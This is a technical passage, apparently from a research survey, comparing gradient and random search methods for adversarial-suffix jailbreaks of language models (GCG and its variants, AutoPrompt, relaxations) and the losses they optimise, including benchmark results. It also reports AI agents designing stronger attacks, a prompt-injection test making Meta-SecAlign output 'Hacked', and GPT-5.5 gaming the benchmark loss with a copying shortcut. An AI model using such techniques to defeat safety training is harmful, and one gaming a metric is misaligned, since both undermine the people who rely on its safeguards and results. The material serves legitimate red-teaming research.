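AutoPrompt chooses a position and then compares swaps there, whereas GCG compares swaps at all positions. Zou and colleagues describe this change as seemingly minor, but it made GCG far more successful than AutoPrompt with the same number of evaluations per step.

A plausible reason is that only some positions offer an improvement at any given time. Suppose 3 of the 20 do. If AutoPrompt picks its position at random, it has a 15% chance of picking one of the three. Otherwise, it spends all its evaluations in that step on a position that offers no improvement. In every step, about 77 of GCG's 512 candidates are at the three useful positions. GCG searches each position less thoroughly, but it rarely wastes a whole step.

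### How accurate is the shortlist?

Li and colleagues measured the accuracy of the gradient's estimates while developing Faster-GCG. They optimised a one-token suffix for 100 steps. At every tenth step, they took the 64 tokens that the gradient ranked highest and compared this ranking with the ranking by exact loss. The agreement was 0.044, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship.

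The test covered only the best 64 tokens out of tens of thousands, so the gradient may still separate those from the rest of the vocabulary quite well, even if it can't order them. The result suggests that GCG is right to draw from its shortlist at random instead of always taking the top tokens.

Since the error grows with distance, Faster-GCG adds a penalty for distant tokens:

score(b) = G(b) + λ‖E(b) − E(a)‖, where a lower score is better.

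In the worked example, G(b) is −6 for the token at 3 and −2 for the token at 1. With λ = 3, their scores become 3 and 1, so the better token, the one at 1, now ranks first. In the real test, with λ = 10, agreement rose from 0.044 to 0.285. However, the published pseudocode still uses the plain gradient to choose the shortlist and uses the penalty only to reorder it, so the penalty cannot recover a good token that the shortlist omits.

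Faster-GCG then draws more often from the top of the reordered list. With its settings of 32 tokens per position and a temperature of 0.1, the top-ranked token has about a 29% chance of being drawn at its position, compared with 3% under GCG's uniform draw. Faster-GCG also records every suffix it has scored to avoid repeat evaluations, which made up about 6% of GCG's total.

Faster-GCG relies heavily on its record of the suffixes it has already tried. On Llama-2, with 64 evaluations per step, it reached an average loss of 0.268, compared with 0.350 for GCG. Without the record, its loss rose to 0.563, probably because a search that favours the top-ranked candidates then keeps returning to the same few suffixes.

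With 512 evaluations per step, the two methods were almost equal, at 0.247 for GCG and 0.244 for Faster-GCG. A better ranking seems to help mainly when the search can check only a few candidates. The improvement at 64 evaluations also appears on Qwen3.5-4B, a newer model that Alibaba released in February 2026. The loss on that model fell from 0.312 to 0.251.

### Correcting the gradient itself

Li, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Generation of Adversarial Examples Against Safety-aligned LLMs*, changed how the gradient is computed. They treated the model that accepts continuous inputs as a stand-in for the real one, which accepts only tokens. They therefore borrowed two techniques from research on attacking image classifiers, where attackers similarly compute gradients on one classifier to fool another.

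The first concerns the blocks that make up a language model. Each block computes something from its input and adds the result to that input:

output = input + R(input).

The gradient flows back through a block by two routes, one directly through the addition and the other through R, the block's computation. Li, Guo and colleagues found that in most blocks of Llama-2 the contributions from the two routes pointed in partly opposite directions, so each weakened the other. Their correction, LSGM, halves the contribution from R.

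One experiment tested which route matters more when a token is actually swapped. It replaced a random token and recorded the activations on both routes, then inserted the altered activations from one route at a time while the model processed the original prompt. Altering the direct route changed the loss much more, which supports giving that route more weight in the gradient.

The second correction, LILA, builds the shortlist using activations at the last prompt token in a middle layer. It measures how these activations have changed since the initial suffix and favours tokens that would push them further in the same direction. The reasoning is that this direction is probably useful, because the exact evaluations have already been selecting suffixes with lower losses. LILA still selects the winning swap by the token-forcing loss, which GCG also uses to build the shortlist.

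The next table shows the share of 100 requests for which the model produced the exact target string. The last row is for a version of LILA that also uses the token-forcing loss to choose the shortlist.

| Method | Evaluations per step | Llama-2 7B | Llama-2 13B | Mistral 7B | Time per suffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 512 | 60% | 58% | 95% | 85 minutes |
| GCG | 20 | 54% | 37% | 73% | 3 minutes |
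| GCG with LSGM | 20 | 72% | 52% | 93% | 3 minutes |
| GCG with LSGM and LILA | 20 | 87% | 62% | 94% | 3 minutes |

With both corrections, 20 evaluations per step did about as well as 512 on two of the models and much better on Llama-2 7B. The token-forcing loss rewards producing the exact target, so the gain on that model comes from a better search. All of these models are from 2023, though, and the balance between the two gradient routes may differ in newer ones.

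### Choosing positions and swapping several tokens

GCG picks positions uniformly at random, but the first-order estimate can also help choose which position to change. The current token's entry, G(a), is the same for every replacement at a given position, so it matters only when comparing positions. Suppose the best replacement at each of two positions has an entry of −3, and the current tokens have entries of +2 and −2. The estimated changes in loss are −3 − 2 = −5 and −3 + 2 = −1, so the first position looks much more promising.

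In *Exploiting the Index Gradients for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models*, Li, Hao and colleagues (2024) examined 1,000 steps of GCG and found that the winning swaps usually replaced tokens with positive gradient entries. Their method, MAGIC, therefore changes only the tokens at those positions.

MAGIC also changes several tokens at once. If J positions have positive entries, each candidate suffix replaces tokens at about √J of them, or four replacements for 16 positions. This lets the search move faster, but the first-order estimate treats the replacements as independent, and tokens that each look good alone can be bad together. The search still rejects such combinations when it evaluates the candidates exactly. MAGIC succeeded on 74% of requests on Llama-2, compared with 54% for GCG, and ran up to 1.5 times as fast. The experiment does not separate the effect of choosing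 positions from the effect of swapping several tokens at once.

### Momentum

The gradient can change sharply after a swap, because the effect of each token depends on the others. Momentum smooths these changes by building the shortlist from a running average of the gradients:

m ← μm + (1 − μ)G, with μ between 0 and 1.

Suppose μ is 0.5 and the average starts at zero. A token with gradient entries of −4, +4 and −4 in three successive steps ends with an average of −1.5. A token with −2 each time ends with −1.75 and ranks higher, although its latest entry is half as large. Averaging therefore favours tokens that look useful over several steps. The drawback is that the older gradients were computed for suffixes that the search has already replaced.

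Momentum has made little difference to GCG so far. In tests by Li, Hao and colleagues, a momentum variant called MAC succeeded on 56% of requests on Llama-2, compared with 54% for plain GCG. That gap is too small to attribute confidently to momentum. Momentum was essential in ADC, where it moves the mixtures directly, but in GCG it affects only which tokens are shortlisted.

### Annealing

Annealing lets a search accept worse solutions fairly often at first and less often later. The name comes from metalworking, where slow cooling lets a metal settle into a more stable structure. In *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) built a version called T-GCG with two temperatures.

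The first temperature, T₁, controls how T-GCG shortlists tokens. GCG takes the 256 tokens with the most negative gradient entries, whereas T-GCG draws 256 at random with probabilities proportional to exp(−G(b)/T₁), where G(b) is the gradient entry for token b. T₁ falls by 4% per step, so the draw increasingly favours tokens with the most negative entries.

The second temperature, T₂, controls the final choice. GCG always takes the candidate with the lowest exact loss, whereas T-GCG chooses a candidate with a probability proportional to exp(−Δ/T₂), where Δ is the difference between its loss and the lowest loss in the batch. T₂ is proportional to the loss, so T-GCG favours low-loss candidates more strongly as the loss falls. If the batch has only two candidates, with losses of 1.00 and 1.01, T-GCG takes the better one 88% of the time when T₂ is 0.005 and 73% of the time when T₂ is 0.01.

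The benefit is uncertain. In tests on Llama-3.2-1B, a small Meta model, that counted success by checking for refusal phrases, T-GCG succeeded 73.6% of the time and GCG 68.7%. But GCG's rate had a standard deviation of about five points across ten runs, and the two methods did about equally well when GPT-4o judged the answers. Doubling T₂ lowered the success rate by both measures. Tan and colleagues call these results preliminary.

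They also describe plain GCG as deterministic, but the published algorithm draws its 512 candidates at random, so annealing adds randomness to a search that already has a good deal of it. The outcome can depend heavily on the draw. When Li, Guo and colleagues ran a 20-evaluation version of GCG ten times to find a suffix for many requests on Llama-2 7B, the success rates ranged from 0.4% to 55.8%.

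### Random search

Random search does not use the gradient. In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024) start with a suffix of 25 tokens. At each iteration, they replace a few neighbouring tokens at a random position and keep the change only if it raises the log probability that the answer begins with a chosen token, such as "Sure". They allow up to 10,000 iterations and up to ten restarts.

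For the French example, the chosen token would be "Bien". Each iteration needs one forward pass and no backward pass, which saves memory. The method also works when the probability of the first token is available but the model's weights are not. On Llama-3 8B, 4,000 iterations took about 21 minutes on a single data-centre graphics card.

The disadvantage is that most random changes do not help. Suppose that one swap in a thousand lowers the loss. The chance that a batch of 512 random swaps contains at least one of these is

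1 − 0.999⁵¹² ≈ 40%.

If a gradient shortlist raises the share of useful swaps to one in a hundred, the chance of finding one becomes 99%. The shortlist can help in this way even if it ranks its tokens badly. This benefit may explain why GCG beat random swaps on both Llama models in Wang and colleagues' tests.

Random search can make a change after every evaluation, whereas GCG evaluates 512 suffixes before it makes a single swap. If useful changes are common, as they may be early in a run, random search can make several of them with the same number of forward passes.

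The results of a search also depend on its starting point. Andriushchenko and colleagues often start with a suffix that has already worked on an easier request, much as *Functional Homotopy* starts with an easier model. They also placed a handwritten prompt around the suffix, so their overall success rates do not measure the effect of random search alone.

### Beam search

Both GCG and random search continue from a single suffix, so they can miss two swaps that work well only in combination. Suppose the current loss is 3.0. Swap A lowers it to 2.5 and swap B lowers it to 2.8. The best swap after A brings the loss to 2.4, but swap C after B brings it to 0.5. A search that always makes the best single swap chooses A and reaches only 2.4. Beam search keeps several suffixes at each step. With a width of two, it keeps the suffixes produced by A and B, tries further swaps from each and finds the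 combination of B and C.

HotFlip used a beam search of width 10. It scored each sequence of changes by adding up their effects as estimated from gradients, recomputing the gradient after each change. For more than 90% of articles, this search made the classifier at least 90% confident in a wrong label. A search that kept only one text at each step did less well.

A version without gradients scores every candidate by its exact loss. Ebrahimi and colleagues reject this option because it takes too much computation. For the French suffix, a beam of width 10 would need up to 6.4 million evaluations per step to cover every single-token swap, so a practical version has to sample. If it scored 512 random swaps per step, each of the ten suffixes would get about 51. A wider beam protects against committing too early to one suffix, but each suffix then gets fewer swaps.

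### Why a longer suffix can end with a worse loss

Andriushchenko and colleagues tested how suffix length affects random search by running it for 1,000 iterations on Gemma-7B, a Google model from 2024, with suffixes of different lengths. The average log probability of "Sure" improved up to a length of about 25 tokens and then got worse, even though a longer suffix offers more solutions.

They attribute the decline to the difficulty of searching a more complex space. The limit on iterations may also have contributed, because 1,000 changes spread evenly come to 40 per position for a 25-token suffix but only about 17 for a 60-token one. A longer run might have favoured a longer suffix, so 25 tokens is not necessarily the best length for Gemma-7B in general.

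Faster-GCG gives some evidence that the best length depends on the search. A variant with 40 tokens instead of 20 reached a lower average loss on all five models tested (on Llama-2, 0.170 instead of 0.268). But this variant could also place the optimised tokens before the request instead of after it, so the extra length may not be the cause of the lower loss.

The Gemma experiment also shows that the loss is an imperfect measure of attack success. The 60-token suffixes had the lowest attack success rate of all the lengths, although their average log probability was not the worst. Andriushchenko and colleagues often saw very long suffixes make the model answer an unrelated request, even when the search had produced "Sure".

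## How much does the search procedure matter when the loss is fixed?

Researchers measure the effect of the search procedure by running several searches with the same loss on the same targets and comparing the results. In 2023, Zou and colleagues compared GCG with AutoPrompt and two continuous relaxations, PEZ and GBDA. Each search optimised 20 tokens for 500 steps to lower the token-forcing loss on Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B.

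### Exact strings and compliant answers

In one test, the model had to output an exact string, and the optimised tokens made up the whole user message. The strings came from a collection that averages 16 tokens per string. In the other test, the optimised tokens followed a harmful request, and any reasonable attempt to comply counted as a success. Each test had 100 cases per model.

| Search | Exact string, Vicuna | Exact string, Llama-2 | Compliant answer, Vicuna | Compliant answer, Llama-2 |
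|---|---|---|---|---|
| GBDA | 0% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| PEZ | 0% | 0% | 11% | 0% |
| AutoPrompt | 25% | 3% | 95% | 45% |
| GCG | 88% | 57% | 99% | 56% |

(One passage in the paper gives 55% instead of 57% for GCG on Llama-2.)

AutoPrompt and GCG perform almost equally well at getting compliant answers from Vicuna, but their success rates differ by 63 points when the same model must produce exact strings. Differences between searches matter more for exact strings because every token has to be right. If decoding always picks the most probable token, the model produces a 16-token string only if each token is its first choice at that position. Suppose one search makes 92% of the target tokens the model's first choice and another makes 99%, and that the tokens are independent. The first search would then produce the whole string 0.92¹⁶ = 26% of the time and the second 0.99¹⁶ = 85% of the time. For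 a three-token target, the figures would be 78% and 97%.

A compliant answer is easier still to get, because the model can comply without opening with the words of the target string. On Vicuna, AutoPrompt got compliant answers in 95 cases out of 100, which left GCG almost no room to do better. Llama-2 was harder to attack, and the two searches differed even in how often they got compliant answers from it.

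The gap on Llama-2 was much wider when a single suffix had to work on many requests. GCG's suffix succeeded on 84% of new requests and AutoPrompt's on 35%. But these figures come from one suffix per search, and GCG's results can vary widely between runs. The exact-string results are more reliable because they come from 100 separate optimisations.

PEZ and GBDA had far less compute than GCG and AutoPrompt, which each scored 512 candidates per step. PEZ and GBDA each updated 16 prompts per step, with one forward and one backward pass per prompt. A backward pass takes about twice as much compute as a forward pass, so each of their steps took about as much compute as 48 forward passes, compared with 515 for GCG. Over 500 steps, GCG used nearly eleven times as much compute, which may partly explain the zeros for PEZ and GBDA.

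### A benchmark with random targets

The *Claudini* researchers compared 33 methods published between 2019 and 2026 and gave each the same amount of compute, 10¹⁷ floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single additions or multiplications. They estimated the cost of a forward pass as

FLOPs = 2 × N × number of tokens,

where N is the number of weights outside the embedding table, and counted a backward pass as twice that.

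Each method had to make the model produce a 10-token target using a 15-token suffix. For a model with 7 billion weights, a forward pass over these 25 tokens takes 3.5 × 10¹¹ FLOPs, so the budget allows about 286,000 passes. This is enough for about 555 steps of GCG, close to the 500 in the original paper, or about 95,000 steps of a relaxation that updates a single prompt. The actual numbers of passes and steps are somewhat lower because the chat format adds tokens.

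The researchers drew the target tokens at random from the vocabulary, leaving out special tokens and sequences that would change when converted to text and back. The prompt contained only the suffix and the chat format, with no question. All the searches minimised the token-forcing loss on five models: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, Gemma-7B and Gemma-2-2B.

Random targets isolate the effect of the search procedure because they remove other ways of succeeding. A model may already be fairly likely to begin with "Bien sûr", and the search's designer can choose a starting text known to encourage the phrase. A random sequence, such as a French word, a bracket, half a Thai word and seven other unrelated tokens, has no meaning to exploit and no pattern that a short hint could convey. Safety training does not specifically discourage the model from producing it either. And because the goal is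 the exact sequence, a search cannot reach a low loss and still miss the goal, the way suffix A did in the French example.

The task also has a solution, since the suffix is five tokens longer than the target, which should leave room for the target and a brief instruction to repeat it. The researchers report that none of the methods found such an instruction.

### What the losses mean

*Claudini* defines the loss as a sum over the target tokens, but the published results are almost certainly averages per token. This can be checked against a uniform guess. If a model gave every token in a vocabulary of V tokens the same probability, the loss would be

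−ln(1/V) = ln V per token.

A uniform guess over Llama-2's 32,000 tokens has a loss of 10.4 per token, or 104 for the whole target. The worst of the 33 methods had a loss of 14.6 on Llama-2. If that were a sum over the target tokens, the suffixes would typically have given each random token a probability of 23%, which is implausibly good for the method in last place. If it is an average, the method did somewhat worse than a uniform guess. The pseudocode for one of the study's own methods also averages the loss over the target tokens.

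The next table gives losses averaged over the five models, with all published methods at their default settings. The last column converts each loss into the probability of one target token.

| Search | Average loss | Probability per target token |
|---|---|---|
| BEAST (a beam search) | 13.58 | 1 in 790,000 |
| *Uniform guess, vocabularies of 32,000 to 256,000* | *10.4 to 12.5* | *1 in 32,000 to 1 in 256,000* |
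| T-GCG (annealing) | 9.95 | 1 in 21,000 |
| AutoPrompt | 9.24 | 1 in 10,000 |
| ADC | 4.47 | 1 in 87 |
| PGD | 4.44 | 1 in 85 |
| GCG | 4.43 | 1 in 84 |
| MAC (momentum) | 3.85 | 1 in 47 |
| GCG with LSGM | 3.23 | 1 in 25 |
| Best agent-designed method | 1.85 | 1 in 6 |

A method can end with a higher loss than a uniform distribution would give, because a language model assigns most of the probability to tokens that would make sense next and very little to a random one. BEAST may therefore have improved on its starting suffixes and still ended above the uniform value.

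With the loss and the compute held fixed, the choice of search changed the probability of a typical target token by a factor of more than 100,000. Even the best search was far from reliably forcing random text on all five models. Its average loss of 1.85 per token corresponds to a probability of about one in 100 million for all ten tokens together.

GCG's large lead over AutoPrompt agrees with the 2023 result. PGD and ADC, which are continuous relaxations, matched GCG, so relaxation is not inherently weak. GBDA and PEZ ranked below AutoPrompt even with the same compute as the other methods, which suggests that their scores of zero in 2023 were not just due to a smaller budget.

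Some methods meant to improve on GCG did much worse than it. T-GCG's loss was more than twice GCG's, possibly because T-GCG makes its final choice more random when the loss is high, and the loss on random targets starts very high. Faster-GCG also ranked below AutoPrompt, although it had matched GCG in its own paper's tests with 512 evaluations per step. Search settings chosen for one type of target can evidently do badly on another.

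The name I-GCG refers to different methods in different papers. *Claudini* uses it for the gradient corrections by Li, Guo and colleagues, and lists GCG with LSGM as "I-GCG-LSGM". *Breadth Beats Depth* (2026), a paper on how to divide a search among several short runs, uses it for a method by Jia and colleagues that changes the target text, the way tokens are updated and the starting suffix. *Claudini* calls that method MC-GCG and reports an average loss of 3.88 for it. Changing the target text changes the loss, so published results for Jia and colleagues' full method do not measure the effect of the search procedure alone.

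### How much tuning changes the ranking

Every search has settings, such as the number of candidates per step or the size of the shortlist. *Claudini* tuned these with Optuna, a program that chooses each new combination of settings based on the losses from earlier trials. The paper ran 100 trials for each of 25 methods on Qwen2.5-7B, then tested the 12 best configurations on new targets and all five models.

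Tuning lowered GCG's average loss from 4.43 to 3.26. This is almost the same as the 3.23 reached by GCG with LSGM at its default settings, the best result among the 33 published methods before tuning. A paper that compares a carefully tuned new method with GCG at its defaults could therefore report an improvement of this size without having a better algorithm. The researchers recommend tuning the older methods just as carefully. Tuning also lowered the loss of MAC to 2.74 and the full I-GCG to 2.51, so both stayed ahead of GCG.

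But good settings for one model can be bad for another, as the results for ADC show:

| Search | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-2-7B | Gemma-7B | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 7.62 | 4.15 | 5.04 | 1.78 | 3.55 |
| GCG, tuned | 5.32 | 3.05 | 3.55 | 1.68 | 2.72 |
| ADC | 8.62 | 6.63 | 4.25 | 0.27 | 2.57 |
| ADC, tuned | 5.24 | 10.89 | 7.02 | 1.27 | 5.74 |
| Best agent-designed method | 0.27 | 4.49 | 2.33 | 1.41 | 0.77 |

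Tuning improved ADC on Qwen, where Optuna had run its trials, but made it worse on every other model, raising its average loss from 4.47 to 6.03. Tuning can also overfit to particular targets. On Qwen, the tuned version of GCG with LSGM had a loss of 1.70 on the targets used for tuning and 2.45 on new ones.

The table also shows that a method's average over models is a poor guide to its performance on any one model. GCG and ADC have nearly the same average, but ADC was far better on Gemma-2-2B and clearly worse on Llama-2. Losses also varied between targets, often with a standard deviation of more than 1, so the tiny differences between the averages for GCG, PGD and ADC are not meaningful.

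### Searches designed by AI agents

The *Claudini* researchers also had Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026, design new search procedures. Working as a coding agent, it read the existing methods and their results, wrote a new method and tested it, repeating this cycle for 100 experiments. The researchers started it on Qwen, then moved it to Llama-2 and finally to Gemma-7B, switching whenever progress stalled.

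Two of the resulting methods tied for the lowest average loss, 1.85. The one in the table combines ADC with a mild version of LSGM. It also sums the losses from ADC's several starting points instead of averaging them, so the number of starting points no longer affects the size of each step.

A separate run with Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, produced essentially the same combination of ADC and LSGM. On new targets for Qwen, Kimi's best method had a loss of 0.24, compared with 0.26 for Claude's. The combination's success is unlikely to be an accident of one run, since two different agents settled on it. The researchers found no fundamentally new algorithm in the agents' work, which mostly recombined published ideas and adjusted their settings.

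The improvement varied by model. On Llama-3, which the agent never used during development, its method reached 0.77, compared with 2.72 for tuned GCG. On Llama-2, which the agent had used, the method did slightly worse than GCG with default settings. Unmodified ADC remained the best search on Gemma-2-2B.

The agent also had an advantage over Optuna in the comparison across models, because it developed its methods on three of them while Optuna ran only on Qwen. Optuna could adjust only a method's existing settings, whereas the agent could change the algorithm. On the other hand, Optuna ran 2,500 trials in total.

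The researchers then tried the agents' methods on a realistic task. Meta-SecAlign is a version of Llama 3 that Meta trained to ignore instructions hidden in untrusted text, such as a document it has to summarise. The task was to make the model output "Hacked" instead of doing what the user asked, by adding 20 optimised tokens to the untrusted text. On the version with 70 billion weights, the best methods from Claude and Kimi succeeded on all 50 test cases, while the best tuned method from the literature succeeded on 82%. The agents had never optimised for this model or task, so their better searches were useful for more than random targets.

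### Starting from the target tokens

A third agent, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found a way within eight attempts to get a very low loss without a better search. The suffix was longer than the target, so a method could place the target's own tokens in the starting suffix. Language models tend to repeat text they have just seen, which makes this an excellent starting point.

With this shortcut, the loss on new targets for Qwen was 0.04, the lowest in the agent comparison. A loss of 0.04 corresponds to a 67% probability of the complete ten-token target. GCG's loss on Qwen was 7.62, which shows that GCG missed very good suffixes that exist.

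Choosing a good starting point is a legitimate part of a search procedure if it helps with the task. But the shortcut of copying the target into the suffix depends on the benchmark giving the suffix room for the whole target, with no other text competing for the model's attention. Copying "Hacked" into an untrusted document is unlikely to make a model output it, especially a model that Meta trained to ignore such text. On Meta-SecAlign-70B, the shortcut method did worse than the best tuned method from the literature. GPT-5.5's best method without the shortcut had a much higher loss on random targets, 2.10, but succeeded on 92% of the Meta-SecAlign cases.

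The researchers told the agent to stop using the shortcut and left it out of their main comparison. If they had looked only at the loss, they would have picked it as the best search.

### Methods without their safety-specific parts

To give all the methods the same loss, the researchers had to remove parts designed for attacks on safety-trained models. These included penalties for refusals, extra weight on the first target token, judges, and terms that favour readable text. They warn that a method that ranks poorly in the benchmark may still work well for its original purpose.

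The random search by Andriushchenko and colleagues lost the most when it was adapted for the benchmark. It had to make the model produce all ten target tokens instead of one, without the usual handwritten prompt or a starting suffix that had already worked. This version ranked below AutoPrompt, but that is weak evidence of how well the complete attack works.

PGD lost a smaller part, the fivefold weight that its original version gives the first target token because the first word matters most when the model might otherwise refuse. SlotGCG normally inserts optimised tokens at chosen places inside the request. With no request available, the adapted version filled half the suffix with fixed random tokens and optimised only the rest. The REINFORCE attack, with its judge replaced by a count of matching tokens, ranked near the bottom.

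These changes were necessary for a controlled comparison. If each method had kept its own loss, a difference in the results could have come from either the loss or the search. The benchmark measures how well a search can optimise an arbitrary target, which is only one factor in whether an attack succeeds.

### A second ranking on newer models

Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026) compared 14 searches on more ordinary targets in *TROPT*. In each run, the search had to make the model begin a compliant answer to one of 15 harmful requests, using the token-forcing loss and at most 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs. The four models included Qwen3-8B from 2025 and Gemma-4-26B from 2026. For each model, Ben-Tov and Sharif ranked the searches by the lowest loss reached in each run, with 1 as the best rank, and averaged the ranks.

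| Search | Average rank out of 14 (approximate) |
|---|---|
| PAL (GCG with small changes to how it samples candidates) | 3 |
| MAC (GCG with momentum) | 3.5 |
| GCG | 4.5 |
| RAL (PAL with random numbers in place of the gradient) | 5 |

Two searches differ significantly under the statistical test if their average ranks are more than 1.48 apart. PAL's lead over GCG is just above this threshold, and MAC's is below it. But MAC also beat GCG on random targets, both before and after tuning, so momentum may well give a small benefit. HotFlip came last by a wide margin, and GBDA, PEZ and the beam searches also ranked in the lower part. Some of the beam searches stopped after using less than a tenth of the permitted compute, which may have worsened their results. *Claudini* avoided this problem by restarting BEAST until it had used its budget, and BEAST still did badly.

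RAL matched GCG without using a gradient. Like GCG, it scores a batch of candidates exactly and keeps a good one, so exact evaluation may account for much of GCG's success on this kind of target. The gradient is still useful, since PAL, which has it, ranked about two places higher than RAL.

The two benchmarks give conflicting results for one family of searches. PAL beat GCG in Ben-Tov and Sharif's tests. The 2024 paper that introduced PAL also contains GCG++, a variant of GCG for attackers with access to the weights. In the *Claudini* benchmark, GCG++ had an average loss of 6.83, much worse than GCG's 4.43. The targets differ, and the implementations may too, so it is hard to tell whether the small changes to GCG's sampling generally help.

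Ranks also don't show how large the differences are, and a search can rank first in every run by a tiny margin. To see whether the ranking mattered in practice, Ben-Tov and Sharif also ranked the searches by how harmful the resulting answers were. The correlation between this ranking and the original was 0.90, where 1 would mean an identical order. The original ranking had a correlation of 0.94 with the ranking on a different task, in which the searches added text to a passage so that a search engine would place it near the top of its results.

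### A task that reverses the order

Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) found that GBDA did better than GCG in a harmless experiment in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*. They gave Qwen2.5-7B a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the conversation) telling it to love a certain animal, then had it continue thousands of number sequences. Each method searched for a system prompt that made the recorded continuations as probable as possible. The loss was still a negative log probability, but over many texts instead of one short target string.

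In theory, the original prompt has the lowest possible average loss, so we can judge the searches against it. The figures below are averages over four animals, measured on answers not used in the search.

| System prompt | Loss | Share of the possible improvement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.523 | 0% |
| Found by GCG | 0.470 | 47% |
| Found by PGD | 0.461 | 55% |
| Found by GBDA | 0.452 | 63% |
| The original prompt | 0.410 | 100% |

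This is the reverse of the order on random targets, where GCG and PGD were level and GBDA was far behind. The difference may arise because Hu, Koyejo and Potts scored each candidate exactly on 256 recorded answers, so comparing hundreds of swaps at every step takes a lot of computation. A relaxation can instead adjust all its tokens at once with each gradient. The task also doesn't require any single string to come out perfectly, so a prompt that is slightly wrong in many places can still do fairly well.

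The researchers gave each of these searches at least as much compute as their own method needed, but do not report giving GCG and GBDA equal amounts. The reversal is therefore less certain than it would be under a common compute limit. All three searches still fell well short of a prompt known to exist.

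## How much does the loss matter when the search procedure is fixed?

Researchers can test a loss by keeping the search procedure, such as GCG or PGD, fixed, changing the loss it minimises, and counting how many of the resulting prompts work. Akar's German experiment was a small test of this kind. Most other tests are attacks on safety-trained models and start from the token-forcing loss, with an affirmative prefix such as "Sure, here is" as the target string.

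### Why the opening of an answer is a useful target

An affirmative prefix is cheap to score and leaves the rest of the answer open. Its probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the answers that begin with it:

p(prefix | x) = Σ p(prefix + rest | x), summed over every possible rest of the answer.

Raising this sum can make a huge number of compliant answers more likely at once. But the sum also includes answers that begin with the prefix and then fail to comply, and the loss does not distinguish between the two.

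Zou and colleagues relied on the model to continue as it had begun, and *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) suggests why this often worked. It reports that safety training mainly changes the probabilities of the first few tokens of an answer, which is enough to make a model begin with a refusal. In one case study, a model without safety training became about as safe as a safety-trained one when it was made to begin with a stock refusal. If safety training changes little after the opening, not much prevents the model from continuing once it has begun to comply.

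### Openings without compliance

Newer models often produce the target opening and still don't comply. *AdvPrefix* (Zhu, Amos and colleagues, 2024) ran GCG with the usual target strings on Llama-2, Llama-3, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-2. It hand-labelled 800 answers to 50 harmful requests and counted an answer as a success only if it was complete, on topic, detailed and realistic. About 90% of the attacks failed on each model. Llama-2 mostly refused, while Gemma-2 rarely refused but usually broke off early or gave an answer that was off topic, vague or sarcastic.

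These failures could still have come from a weak search, so Zhu and colleagues grouped the attacks by their final loss. Attacks with a lower loss met fewer refusals but more incomplete and unfaithful answers, and the overall failure rate stayed above 80%. The researchers then replaced the search with prefilling, which means they wrote the target string into the start of the model's answer and let the model continue. This has the same effect as a loss of zero. The refusals disappeared, but the success rate was not much higher than GCG's.

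Prefilling differs slightly from a perfect search, because a suffix that forces the opening could also influence the rest of the answer. But the token-forcing loss does not reward that influence.

*GCG Attack On A Diffusion LLM* (2026) found a similar mismatch on a newer kind of model, which fills in a whole answer over several passes instead of writing it from left to right. In the most successful version of the attack, which placed the optimised tokens before the request, the share of runs that found a working prompt at some step was 11 percentage points higher than the share that returned one at the end. The loss fluctuated during these runs and did not identify the best prompt.

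### Consistent losses

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, described this problem before anyone used GCG on chat models. They studied thirteen defences meant to stop small changes to an input from fooling a classifier, and broke all of them. They recommend that an attack use a consistent loss, for which a better value always means a stronger attack. If lower values are better and P(x) is the probability that prompt x produces the wanted behaviour, the condition is

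L(x) < L(x′) implies P(x) > P(x′).

With a consistent loss, the prompt with the lowest loss also has the highest chance of success. Tramèr and colleagues point out that if the loss is inconsistent, an attack can fail even when the optimiser finds the lowest possible loss. They call this a deeper problem than a loss that is hard to minimise, and found it in five of their thirteen case studies.

The token-forcing loss is inconsistent because it measures only one of the quantities that determine success. Write q for the probability of the target opening, a for the probability of a wholly French answer after that opening, and b for the probability of one after any other opening. Then

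P = q × a + (1 − q) × b,

and the token-forcing loss is −log q. In the French example, suffix A had q = 0.6 and P = 0.1, which would follow from a = 0.15 and b = 0.025. Suffix B had q = 0.2 and P = 0.5, which would follow from a = 0.9 and b = 0.4. If a better search raised q to 1 for suffix A and left a unchanged, only 15% of the answers would be in French.

Prefilling sets q to 1, so the prefilling experiment suggests that a is low on the newer models. If a is instead high for nearly every suffix, success rises with q and the inconsistency hardly matters. This was probably the case with Vicuna in 2023, when GCG almost always got a compliant answer.

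### Choosing better target strings

The simplest remedy keeps the token-forcing loss and changes the target string. AdvPrefix, the method that Zhu and colleagues propose, chooses strings for each request and each model. It first collects candidate openings from models without safety training. It then prefills the attacked model's answer with each candidate, has the model finish it 25 times and lets a judge score the results. The share of successes is an estimate of a. AdvPrefix also computes the loss of each candidate before the search begins, as an indication of how hard the string will be to force. It combines the two in a score, where higher is better:

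score = 20 × log(share of successes) − initial loss.

Suppose the judge accepts 80% of the answers that begin with the first candidate and 40% of those that begin with the second, and the candidates' initial losses are 12 and 5. With natural logarithms, their scores are −16.5 and −23.3, so the first candidate ranks higher even though it is harder to force.

The method can also give credit for any of several strings:

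L(x) = −log(p(t¹ | x) + p(t² | x) + …), where t¹, t² and so on are the target strings.

For the French task, the strings could be "Bien sûr", "Voici" and "Pour". If suffix B gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2, its loss is −log 0.7 ≈ 0.36. If suffix A gives "Bien sûr" a probability of 0.6 and the other two a total of only 0.02, its loss is −log 0.62 ≈ 0.48, so the loss now correctly ranks B first.

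Zhu and colleagues ran GCG for 1,000 steps with a 20-token suffix and changed only the targets. The success rates below are averages over four runs per request.

| Model | Usual target | One chosen target | Four chosen targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 13% | 24% | 26% |
| Llama-3 8B | 13% | 55% | 54% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 17% | 45% | 60% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 11% | 42% | 40% |

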